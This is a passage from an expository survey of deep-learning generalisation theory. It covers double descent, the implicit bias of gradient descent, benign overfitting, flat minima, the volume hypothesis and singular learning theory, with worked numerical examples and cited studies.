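| Path norm (combined strength of all routes through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Variation between gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The last column helps detect measures that succeed for trivial reasons. A measure that recorded only a network's depth would score 0.36 over all pairs but 0.11 when one setting changes at a time.

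Sharpness, the best measure in the table, is how easily small changes to the parameters raise the training error. Its score of 0.48 means it ranked about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. VC dimension scored below zero because deeper and wider networks tended to have smaller gaps.

These are correlations, and a setting such as the learning rate could affect both sharpness and test error without one causing the other. The networks were also small, and both datasets consisted of images. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that the method of Jiang and colleagues can hide both failures and successes, and that researchers should test whether a measure works across different conditions. An average score can be high even if the measure fails badly under some conditions.

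*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) found that small changes to training can greatly alter many of these measures while hardly affecting the network's performance. Using a different learning rate or variant of SGD can change whether the path norm rises or falls with more data. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such changes, but did not reflect differences in the data's complexity.

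### Double descent

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed both the classical warning about overfitting and the success of large networks in a single curve. They increased the size of several kinds of model, including neural networks and collections of decision trees. The test error fell, then rose to a peak where the model was just large enough to fit every training example, and then fell again. They called this pattern double descent.

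A model trained on one record shows why the peak occurs. Suppose it predicts w times x, and the record has x = 0.1 and an outcome that is 0.5 too high because of noise. To fit that outcome exactly, w has to be too high by 5, which makes predictions far too high for cases with larger values of x. A model with 100 features, each typically about 1 in size, can fit the same noise by changing each weight by only about 0.005, which typically shifts a new prediction by about 0.05. This assumes that training finds the smallest weights that fit, as gradient descent does for linear models when it starts from zero.

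The same happens with more records. For linear regression with n records, p parameters and independent, bell-shaped features of equal variance, noise increases the average squared error by p/(n − p − 1) times the noise variance when p is below n − 1, and by n/(p − n − 1) times the noise variance when p is above n + 1. The table gives these multiples for 100 records.

| Parameters | Extra error from noise |
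|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near 100 parameters, the model can only just fit the records, and fitting even a little noise can require huge weights. With many more parameters, it can spread the noise over many small weights. The total error may not fall as far as the table suggests, because a model with more parameters than records also misses part of the true pattern.

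More data can therefore make predictions worse, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows. With 100 parameters, going from 50 to 98 records raises the multiple from 1 to 98. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found that extra data can also hurt deep networks, and that test error can rise and then fall again during a single training run. They explained both results by measuring a network's capacity as the number of examples its training procedure can fit, a number that increases with training time. In one example from *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), the networks learn from CIFAR-10 images, 15 per cent of which have deliberately corrupted labels.

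Later work has made double descent look less mysterious. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to the physicist Manfred Opper, about three decades earlier, and shows that it also occurs in linear models. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that wrong labels raise the peak and shift it towards larger models, but that some combinations of network and task have no peak.

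Common training practices can also remove double descent. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers no longer expect it when they use early stopping, ending training before the network fits its data too closely. Studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it either, according to the same paper. Sterkenburg and colleagues also describe work by Alicia Curth and colleagues on several simpler methods, which did not include deep networks. Curth's team counted the effective number of parameters in these methods and recovered the classical curve with a single descent.

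Models that fit noisy data exactly can still predict well, but bounds on the gap between training and test error are poorly suited to explaining why. Suppose noise makes even the best possible model wrong about 10 per cent of new cases. A model with zero training error then has a gap at least that large, however many records it trains on. A small gap therefore can't explain why such a model predicts well. The explanation has to distinguish it from other models that fit the same records perfectly but predict badly.

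## Does gradient descent steer networks towards solutions that generalise?

Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with features (1, 2) and outcome 5. Weights of (5, 0) fit the example exactly, since 5 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 5. So do weights of (1, 2), since 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. For a new case with features (0, 1), the first pair of weights predicts 0 and the second predicts 2. Both pairs have zero training error, but gradient descent starting from zero weights always ends at (1, 2). This tendency is called an implicit bias because it comes from the training procedure rather than the objective.

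### Why the weights end up small

The gradient of the squared error in this example is 2 × (prediction − 5) × (1, 2), so every step is a multiple of (1, 2). With a step size of 0.05, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then to (0.75, 1.5), and the error halves with each step. The weights can only reach points of the form (c, 2c), and the only such point that fits the example is (1, 2).

It is also the solution with the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its norm is about 2.2, compared with 5 for (5, 0). The same holds with more examples. Each step is a weighted sum of the examples' feature lists, so the final weights are too. Any other solution differs from this one by a change that affects no training prediction. That change is at right angles to every training example, and therefore to the final weights, so adding it increases their norm.

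The result depends on the starting point. Weights of (4, −2) also predict 0 for the training example, but from there the same steps lead to (5, 0). In general, gradient descent on a linear model finds the solution closest to where it started. Litman and Guo show that weight decay removes this dependence in linear models. It gradually erases the part of the starting weights that fitting the data doesn't change. With a little weight decay, both starting points in this example lead to weights just short of (1, 2).

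The smallest-norm solution can still be wrong, as in the wristband example, and it depends on the choice of units. If someone records the second feature in units a tenth as large, the training example becomes (1, 20), the new case becomes (0, 10), and the prediction rises from 2 to about 2.5. In units ten times as large, the prediction falls to about 0.1.

Lavie and colleagues explain that features with larger values need smaller weights, so gradient descent relies on them more. In their polynomial example, the higher-degree terms have smaller values. A term of degree 10 needs a weight about 4.6 times as large as the constant term's to have the same typical size. Gradient descent starting from zero weights therefore fits as much of the data as possible with low-degree terms and uses higher-degree terms mainly for the rest. With many more terms than records, almost any number of terms worked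 well, whereas smaller models needed the right number. The bias towards low-degree terms comes as much from the way the polynomials were written as from gradient descent.

### Wide margins in classification

A classifier trained with the logarithmic loss never reaches a loss of exactly zero, because larger weights always make its correct answers more confident. Its weights keep growing, but they settle into a direction. Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a flat boundary can separate a linear classifier's training cases, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin, the one farthest from the nearest training cases.

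The cases nearest the boundary have the most influence because those the model already classifies correctly and confidently have almost no effect on training. If the model's log-odds for the correct class are 5 for one case and 10 for another, the slope of the loss is about 150 times larger for the first. As the weights grow, the nearest cases come to determine almost every step. The starting point eventually stops mattering, unlike in the regression example, because it makes up an ever smaller share of the weights.

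But this takes a very long time. The weights grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles them. A classifier trained for an ordinary length of time may still be some way from the largest margin.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) cites a related result for deep networks, by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li. It applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. In these networks, a smoothed version of the margin keeps growing under gradient descent. *Neural Expansion* also measured how far one can move from a training image before the network's classification changes. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the average distance grew by more than half between the first and the fiftieth pass through the data. The distance grew in directions to which the network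 was insensitive and shrank in the most sensitive directions. In a ten-pass run, these distances had a 0.99 correlation with test accuracy, but both tend to rise during training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that one causes the other.

### Low rank, and an example that no norm explains

Changing how a model uses its parameters can change the implicit bias, even if the data and the loss stay the same. Suppose the two weights in the opening example are squares of the parameters that gradient descent adjusts, and both weights start at 0.01. With tiny steps, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to its feature, so when the first weight has grown k-fold, the second has grown k²-fold. Training ends with weights of about (0.16, 2.42). If both weights start at 0.0001 instead, training ends with weights of about (0.016, 2.49). The first feature then contributes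 almost nothing to the prediction, although (1, 2) still fits and has a smaller norm.

Something similar happens in matrix factorisation, which can fill the gaps in a table of viewers' film ratings. The model represents the table as a product of two or more matrices, and training adjusts their entries to match the known ratings. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build it, so in a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues found in 2017 that gradient descent from small starting values tends to fill the gaps so that the table has a low rank, even when the matrices are large enough to produce any table. They conjectured that gradient descent finds the table that matches the known ratings with the smallest nuclear norm, a standard measure of a matrix's size.

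In 2020, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen gave a counterexample with a two-by-two table.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | missing | 1 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 |

Under the paper's assumptions, the table's determinant (top left × bottom right minus top right × bottom left) keeps the same sign throughout training. If it starts out positive and the two known 1s are already nearly right, the missing top-left entry must be larger than about 1 divided by the bottom-right entry. When training has brought the bottom-right entry down to 0.01, the missing entry is above about 100. As the training error approaches zero, the missing entry grows without limit, and so does every norm of the table, even though putting 0 in the gap would keep the norm small.

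Gradient descent is therefore not minimising any norm here. The table does approach rank one, so Razin and Cohen proposed low rank as a better description of the bias. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) cites later work in which Razin and colleagues found similar preferences in more complex factorisations, including some that correspond to deep convolutional networks. A low-rank bias is useful if the data consist of a few patterns, as film ratings may. Otherwise, it can produce an enormous rating for a film that nobody has seen.

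### When fitting noise does little harm

Researchers call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy outcomes exactly but still predicts well. Lavie and colleagues distinguish this from tempered overfitting, where the noise makes predictions clearly worse but still roughly right, and from catastrophic overfitting, where predictions are wrong almost everywhere. The peak of double descent is an example of catastrophic overfitting.

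Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out in 2020 when overfitting is benign for the smallest-norm solution in linear regression. The data need a few strong directions, which carry the true pattern, and a very large number of weak ones, which can absorb the noise. Let λᵢ be the variance of the data in direction i, from largest to smallest. If the first k directions are the strong ones, the effective number of weak directions is

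R = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², summed over i > k.

Up to constant factors, noise then increases the squared error by (k/n + n/R) times the noise variance, where n is the number of records. Benign overfitting therefore requires k to be much smaller than n, and R to be much larger than n. The total variance divided by the largest λ must also be small compared with n, or the model loses too much of the true pattern.

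Suppose there are 1,000 records, ten strong features with a variance of 1 and 100,000 weak features with a variance of 0.0001. Then the ratio of strong features to records (k/n) and the ratio of records to weak features (n/R) are both 0.01, so the noise adds about 2 per cent of its variance to the error on new cases. The model spreads the noise over many tiny weights, as in the second descent of double descent. With only 1,100 weak features, the noise would add about nine times its variance.

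These conditions concern the data as much as the training procedure. The same algorithm finds the smallest-norm solution in both versions of the example, but that solution predicts well in only one. If the true pattern depended on the weak features, the model would also miss most of it. Theorists have extended the analysis to some methods with fixed kernels, but a deep network's features change during training, so it's hard to check whether the network meets such conditions.

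### Broad patterns first

Gradient descent learns some parts of a pattern faster than others. Suppose two patients each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other, and the correct outputs are 6 and 4. If a network with a fixed kernel starts by predicting 0 for both, the average of its predictions approaches 5 at a rate of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, while the difference between them approaches 2 at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

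| Training time | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.35 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 5.43 | 4.53 |
| 10 | 5.86 | 4.14 |
| Limit | 6 | 4 |

At time 3, the network has learned over 99 per cent of the average but less than half of the difference. The rates 1.8 and 0.2 are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, and the average and the difference correspond to its eigenvectors. For any number of training cases, if the loss is squared error, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time. Patterns that many similar cases share have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster than the details that separate similar cases, which have small eigenvalues.

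Nasim Rahaman and colleagues called this spectral bias in 2019, after finding that networks trained on a mixture of sine waves learn the slow waves before the fast ones. This bias helps prediction if the true pattern is broad and the noise is spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, because early stopping then captures most of the pattern and little of the noise. But if the outcome depends on fine details, early stopping misses them.

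Spectral bias also can't explain why networks trained until they fit all their training data still generalise. With a fixed kernel, training to zero error leads to the same final solution whatever the order in which patterns are learned, and that solution fits the noise too. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), tangent-kernel theory explains why very wide networks can fit their data and how fast they do it, but only partly explains representation learning and transfer between tasks.

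### Flat minima and large steps

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima of the training loss, meaning those with low sharpness, should generalise better, partly because their parameters can be specified less precisely, which gives the network a shorter description. Sharpness relative to the size of the weights also predicted the generalisation gap fairly well in the large comparison by Jiang and colleagues.

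Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that the same network can be flat or sharp depending on how one writes its parameters. Suppose a model predicts a × b × x, and its only training example has x = 1 and outcome 4. Setting a = b = 2 gives the same prediction for every x as setting a = 20 and b = 0.2. But the maximum curvature of the loss, 2(a² + b²), is 16 with the first setting and about 800 with the second. In many deep networks, one can likewise multiply the weights in one layer by 10 and divide those in the next by 10 without changing any prediction.

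In this example, both minima are equally sharp if sharpness is measured relative to the size of the weights, because raising either parameter by 10 per cent raises the prediction by 10 per cent at both. But the example still means that raw flatness can't be what makes a network generalise.

The step size could still matter, because it limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle at. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. With a step size of 0.05, the limit is 40. Gradient descent could settle at the minimum with curvature 16, but near the one with curvature 800 it would overshoot further with every step.

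Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the curvature often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there. They called this the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, and treat the step size as a way to control sharpness. This explains why larger steps lead to flatter minima, but not why flatter minima should predict better. In the example with a and b, large steps rule out the sharper minimum without changing any predictions.

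The experimental evidence is mixed. Pierre Foret and colleagues showed in 2021 that training networks to seek flat regions can improve their accuracy. But in 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation in modern networks, even when they adjusted it for the scale of the weights. In several of their comparisons, the sharper networks did better on data from a different source than the training data.

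### Is the noise in SGD necessary?

SGD's steps are noisy because each uses only a few random examples. Many researchers thought this noise was essential to generalisation, for instance because it might push the parameters out of sharp minima. Nitish Keskar and colleagues found in 2017 that training with large batches, which makes the steps less noisy, tended to end at sharper minima and give higher test error.

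Jonas Geiping and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the whole dataset at every step. With the usual settings, the networks did much worse than networks trained with SGD. They reached about 95 per cent test accuracy, the same as with SGD, after the researchers trained them for longer, limited the size of the gradients and added a penalty on large ones.

Noise from small batches therefore isn't necessary for good generalisation, at least on this dataset. It may still help in ordinary training, since Geiping and colleagues meant their explicit penalty to imitate one of SGD's implicit biases.

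### Litman and Guo's signal channel and reservoir

Most of the results so far concern linear models, fixed kernels or special factorisations. Litman and Guo's theory also covers networks whose kernel changes during training. It tracks the errors on the training cases instead of the parameters. In this theory, a direction is a combination of those errors, such as the average of two patients' errors or the difference between them. The signal channel consists of the directions in which the training run could reduce the loss, and the reservoir of those in which it could not.

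Suppose two patients have identical records, but one stayed in hospital for four days and the other for six. A network has to give both the same prediction. Gradient descent moves that prediction towards five days, where the two patients' effects on the parameters cancel out. Training removes the average of their errors, which is in the signal channel, but not the difference between them, which is in the reservoir, so each patient's prediction remains wrong by a day.

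Litman and Guo prove that error in the reservoir has no effect on predictions for new cases, because training can change those predictions only through the parameters, and this error never moves the parameters. If the difference between the two patients was due to chance, it is good that the network has not learned it.

| | In the signal channel | In the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| True pattern | The network learns it | The network misses it |
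| Noise | It can distort new predictions | It has no effect on new predictions |

The signal channel can contain a lot of noise. In an experiment where 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, it held both the true structure and the wrong labels.

The paper also attributes benign overfitting to noise that sits in the reservoir, which doesn't seem right for a network that fits its training data exactly. Such a network has no training error left to sit in the reservoir, so it has learned all the noise through the signal channel. In linear regression, fitting the noise does little harm if the data meet Bartlett and colleagues' conditions, and that explanation doesn't involve the reservoir.

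### Drift against diffusion

Litman and Guo explain noise inside the signal channel by distinguishing steady movement from random movement. Suppose each of 10,000 training steps moves a prediction by 0.01. The steps add up to 100 if they all go the same way, but typically to only about 1 if each goes up or down at random. Examples that share a true pattern keep pushing the parameters the same way, which they call drift. The random choice of examples for each batch produces diffusion, which grows only with the square root of training time.

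A wrong label pushes the same way each time the network sees it, so it isn't random in this sense. The theorem therefore has a separate term for label noise, which grows in proportion to training time but is smaller than the true pattern's drift by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, it is about 1 per cent of that drift, ignoring constants. Collecting more data reduces this share, but training for longer doesn't.

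This part of the theorem relies on the strong assumption that, in the noisy directions, the network's gradient on an example would be nearly the same if that example and one other had been left out of the training data. But a network that has memorised a wrong label has almost no error on it, and would have a large error if it had never seen the label. The assumption therefore excludes much of the memorisation that the theory is supposed to explain.

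The theorem also doesn't show that SGD's noise is useful. Diffusion only disturbs new predictions further, and there is no diffusion if every step uses the whole dataset. This is consistent with Geiping and colleagues' results, but it gives no reason to prefer small batches.

### What a theory of a finished run can explain

In the experiment described earlier, the movements Litman and Guo calculated for new cases correlated closely with the actual ones, but the calculation needs the network's gradients on those cases throughout the run. They show that the training cases alone are not enough by constructing two networks that have identical predictions, gradients and losses on the training cases throughout their runs. The second network's function has an extra bump around one new case, where there are no training examples, so the two networks make different predictions for it. Assuming that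 networks are smooth limits such differences, but the resulting guarantee is useful only if the network is much smoother than the dimension of the data requires.

The theory is therefore better at tracing how a trained network came to generalise than at predicting whether an untrained one will. Its main equations hold wherever the data came from, even for a network trained on random labels, which does no better than guessing on new cases. They don't explain why true labels lead a network to develop a kernel that puts the right pattern in the signal channel.

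One part of the paper does make a prediction that others can test. Litman and Guo derive a rule that updates a parameter only if its gradient is consistent enough across the examples in a batch. For a batch of b examples, the square of the average gradient must exceed the variance of the examples' gradients divided by b − 1. For 32 examples whose gradients have a standard deviation of 1, the average must be above 0.18 in size.

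They tried a smoothed version of this rule on a small language model that was learning which of two answers is better, after swapping the labels on 30 per cent of the training pairs. The model's final accuracy on correctly labelled pairs was 64.1 per cent, compared with 56.6 per cent with a standard optimiser. The paper is a preprint, this experiment had only three runs per method, and no independent test seems to have appeared yet. If the result holds up, it would also mean that ordinary training let a good deal of avoidable noise into the model's predictions.

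## Would most networks that fit the data generalise, however they were found?

Someone could in principle train a network without gradient descent, by drawing random values for all its parameters until one draw fit every training example. This procedure does not favour small weights, wide margins or flat minima. According to the volume hypothesis, it would still usually find a network that predicts new cases well, because most of the parameter settings that fit the data compute simple functions. A function is a complete rule from inputs to outputs, and many parameter settings can compute the same one. If the hypothesis is right, networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, and much less because of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

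A forum post, *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, separates two claims in this argument, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that simple functions occupy most of the parameter space, and the second is that training tends to find functions that occupy a lot of it.

### Why simple functions take up more space

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with computer programs. Suppose every program is a string of 1,000 bits, but the computer stops reading at the first "END". If a function's program takes 20 bits, including the "END", the other 980 bits can be anything, so about one string in a million (2⁻²⁰) computes that function. For a function whose program takes 200 bits, the fraction is 2⁻²⁰⁰. Although all strings are equally likely, a random string is far more likely to compute the simpler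 function. This advantage comes from the unused bits, and it would disappear if each program appeared only once in the list of possible strings.

Networks have unused parameters too. Suppose a small network has 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, and a large network has the same inputs and output but 1,000 hidden units. The large network computes the same function as the small one if ten of its hidden units copy the small network's weights and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. Those 990 units can't affect the output, so their 99,000 incoming weights can take any values. Copying the small network this way fixes only 2,000 of the large network's 101,000 weights.

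If each weight has four possible values, a random draw gives those 2,000 the right values with probability 4⁻²⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. A function that needed all 101,000 weights to have particular values would be far less likely, with a probability of about 2⁻²⁰²⁰⁰⁰ (ignoring the different orders in which the units could appear).

### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this by sampling ten billion random networks with seven yes/no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Some functions came up again and again, whereas if all of them were equally likely, the ten billion networks would almost certainly all have computed different functions. Based on a curve fitted to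 the results, the most common function accounts for about 1 per cent of draws. The common functions were all simple by several measures, such as how much the list of their outputs can be compressed.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can show only about ten of these directly, so the rest is an extrapolation from the curve. They also cite a theoretical bound on how often a random draw computes a function f,

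P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b don't depend on f. The bound means that complicated functions must be rare. It doesn't mean that every simple function is common.

A preference for simple functions helps only if the true pattern is simple, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on complicated functions, it generalised badly. Because generalisation also depends on what the network has to predict, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, treat the preference for simplicity as the more basic explanation. They describe a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who put networks into a "chaotic" regime, where similar inputs produce very different outputs. This weakened the preference for simple functions and made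 generalisation worse. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation, though the change could also have affected the optimiser's behaviour.

### From volume to test error

Suppose a share p of all parameter settings computes the true function. Someone drawing settings at random needs about 1/p draws to find one that does, so they will usually find a network that fits the data by then. In effect, they choose from about 1/p networks, which they could have drawn before seeing any records.

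A network with test error ε fits all n training examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Among 1/p networks, the expected number with an error of at least ε that fit by luck is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p. This falls below 1 when ε is larger than

ln(1/p) / n.

If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and there are 50,000 examples, this is 693/50,000, or about 1.39 per cent. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a version that holds with a chosen level of confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the figure rises only to 1.41 per cent.

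The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula, and p depends on the labels. The argument can therefore give different answers for true and random labels, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed any explanation must. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label CIFAR-10's training photographs, so on average a random draw fits a given labelling with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Putting that into the formula gives a limit of 230 per cent, which guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. For the true labels, p could be much larger, but it would still be far too small to measure by drawing networks and counting how many fit.

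### Theorems for networks with a small explanation

Buzaglo and colleagues assume that some small network labels every case correctly and count the ways to embed it in the large one, so they don't need to measure p. Their theorem covers networks of any depth whose weights take a fixed number of values, including zero. The table applies this count to the earlier example, with 10 hidden units in the small network, four values per weight and 50,000 training examples.

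| Hidden units in the large network | Error limit from embedded copies | Error limit from counting all networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 280% |
| 2,000 | 8.3% | 560% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 2,800% |

The extra units still add constraints, because each one's outgoing weight has to be zero. In deeper networks they can add many more, since every connection from an unused unit to a used one has to be zero. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving each unit its own scaling factor reduces the number of constraints, because setting that factor to zero switches off the whole unit.

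It is hard to check whether a small enough network exists for a real task. For ResNet50, an image classifier with an error of about 25 per cent on ImageNet, the theorem would require a network that makes no errors and has about 5 per cent of ResNet50's width and 159,000 parameters. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that training might fail to find such a network even if it exists. Their version of the theorem for small networks that make some mistakes requires many more examples for the same accuracy.

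The argument must change when weights can take any value in a range, because a random draw has zero probability of copying a weight exactly. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, allow each copied weight to vary within a small interval around the original. The large network then computes nearly the same function as the small one if the small one is stable, meaning that slight changes to its weights change its outputs only slightly. They also give each unused unit a negative constant and keep its incoming weights from the inputs and the used units tiny, so it always outputs zero. The unused units' outgoing weights can then take any values in the range.

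For noiseless data, they prove that with high probability the error is at most about

wdWD / n,

where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of examples. The error here is the share of new cases for which the prediction misses by more than a chosen tolerance. The factor d appears because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, and Madhow and Wang obtain better rates for deep networks that limit this growth.

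The short formula leaves out constants and logarithms, which are large. Suppose a network of width 10 and depth 3 explains the data, the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10, and there are five million examples. The formula gives a limit on the error of 6 per cent. If there are 100 inputs, the weights and inputs all lie between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.01, the theorem's logarithmic term raises this limit to about 166 per cent. That is before including a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. The theorem shows how the error should shrink with more data, but it doesn't give a useful limit for this network.

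Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt m of the training labels. The random network must fit the false labels too, and the rate becomes W(wD + m)d/n. To prove this, they extend the small network with a part that adds a narrow spike around each corrupted example, so the combined network fits the false labels while hardly changing any other prediction. This construction shows that enough suitable networks exist, but they don't claim that random networks contain such spikes.

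If a fixed share of the labels is false, the limit on the error is roughly the width W times that share, leaving out logarithms. With a width of 1,000 and 1 per cent of labels corrupted, the limit is 1,000 per cent. The result shows that a random network can generalise despite some false labels, but it doesn't explain how wide networks predict well after fitting many of them.

### Training by guessing

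Changing the optimiser is a simple way to separate its effect from that of the architecture. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that an image classifier generalised far better than a linear model with each of 13 training methods, 11 of them gradient-based. But all 13 methods improve a network step by step, so they could share a bias towards networks that generalise.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis and tested it by guess and check, drawing random parameters until the network fit the training examples. They used LeNet, an image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, to distinguish two classes of images after training on 2 to 32 examples. They also made the network fit the training examples while misclassifying 10,000 test images, so fitting the data didn't guarantee good predictions.

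Chiang and colleagues found that guessed networks were about as accurate as those trained by SGD, but only when they compared networks with similar training losses after adjusting for the size of the weights. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks had higher losses. If SGD tends to find networks with lower losses that predict better, that is a benefit of SGD, so the restriction removes part of what the experiment was supposed to measure.

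Another problem, reported by Peleg and Hein (2024) in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, was that Chiang and colleagues had started SGD with weights drawn between −1 and 1, which are unusually large for such a network. Once the network classified the training examples correctly, its large weights already made its predictions very confident, so the gradients were tiny and training almost stopped before the margins could widen.

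Peleg and Hein trained networks on 16 handwritten digits to tell 0 from 7. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, but guessing didn't improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change this network's classifications. Running SGD on networks that guessing had found improved almost all of them, even though they already fitted the training data.

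They also found that widening the networks improved SGD but hardly affected guessing. Adding layers made guessing worse and either didn't help SGD or made it worse too. They attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for small training sets.

The effects of width and depth differ between studies. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, guessing generalises worse with more width and better with more depth. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, wider networks sampled at random usually generalised slightly better, and the effect of depth was mixed. The volume of good solutions evidently depends on the kind of network and data, so a result for one kind can't establish the hypothesis for all.

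### Does the optimiser matter less with more data?

Guessing soon takes too many attempts as the number of labels grows. A coin-tossing classifier fits 16 yes/no labels about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 labels about once in four billion. Pakman and colleagues therefore used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm changes a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to move to accuracy combinations it has already visited often, so it also reaches very rare networks. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

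Each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, and the base design had about 76,000 weights. The table gives the base design's test accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten classes.

| Data and training examples | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
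| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that architecture matters more as the data grow. For all three designs they tried, gradient descent's lead in percentage points was smaller with 600 examples than with 30. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a study by Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, typical networks with a low training loss did at least as well as networks trained by carefully tuned SGD, although in one model this stopped being true when the network was wide enough.

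The trend is less clear than it looks in percentage points, because two accuracies approaching 100 per cent have to move closer together. With 30 MNIST examples, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent's lead also grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six combinations of design and dataset. Two-valued weights make counting possible, but ordinary networks don't have them, and 600 examples is a very small training set.

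### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. The theory measures how quickly the volume of parameter settings around a solution shrinks as we require a lower loss.

Suppose two models each have parameters a and b, both between −1 and 1. The first has a loss of a² + b², and the second has a loss of (ab)². For the first model's loss to be below 0.0001, both parameters have to be close to zero, and only 0.008 per cent of settings qualify. For the second, either parameter can be close to zero, or both can be fairly small, and 5.6 per cent of settings qualify.

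As ε approaches zero, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, so it is 1 when the loss is a² + b². When the loss is (ab)², λ is only ½, as if the model had one parameter instead of two.

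A Bayesian learner weighs this volume against how well each solution fits. With n examples, the free energy of a region of parameter space is approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest average loss in that region. The learner gives more probability to regions with lower free energy. Suppose one solution has λ = 500 and another has λ = 1,000, and there are 50,000 examples. The learner prefers the simpler solution unless its average loss is higher by more than 500 × ln(50,000)/50,000, or about 0.11. With five million examples, the limit is only about 0.0015, so the learner will accept a more complicated solution for a much smaller improvement in fit.

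If the model can represent the true pattern, a Bayesian learner's expected excess log loss on new cases is about λ/n. This resembles ln(1/p)/n, with λ measuring how hard it is to find the right function in a large parameter space.

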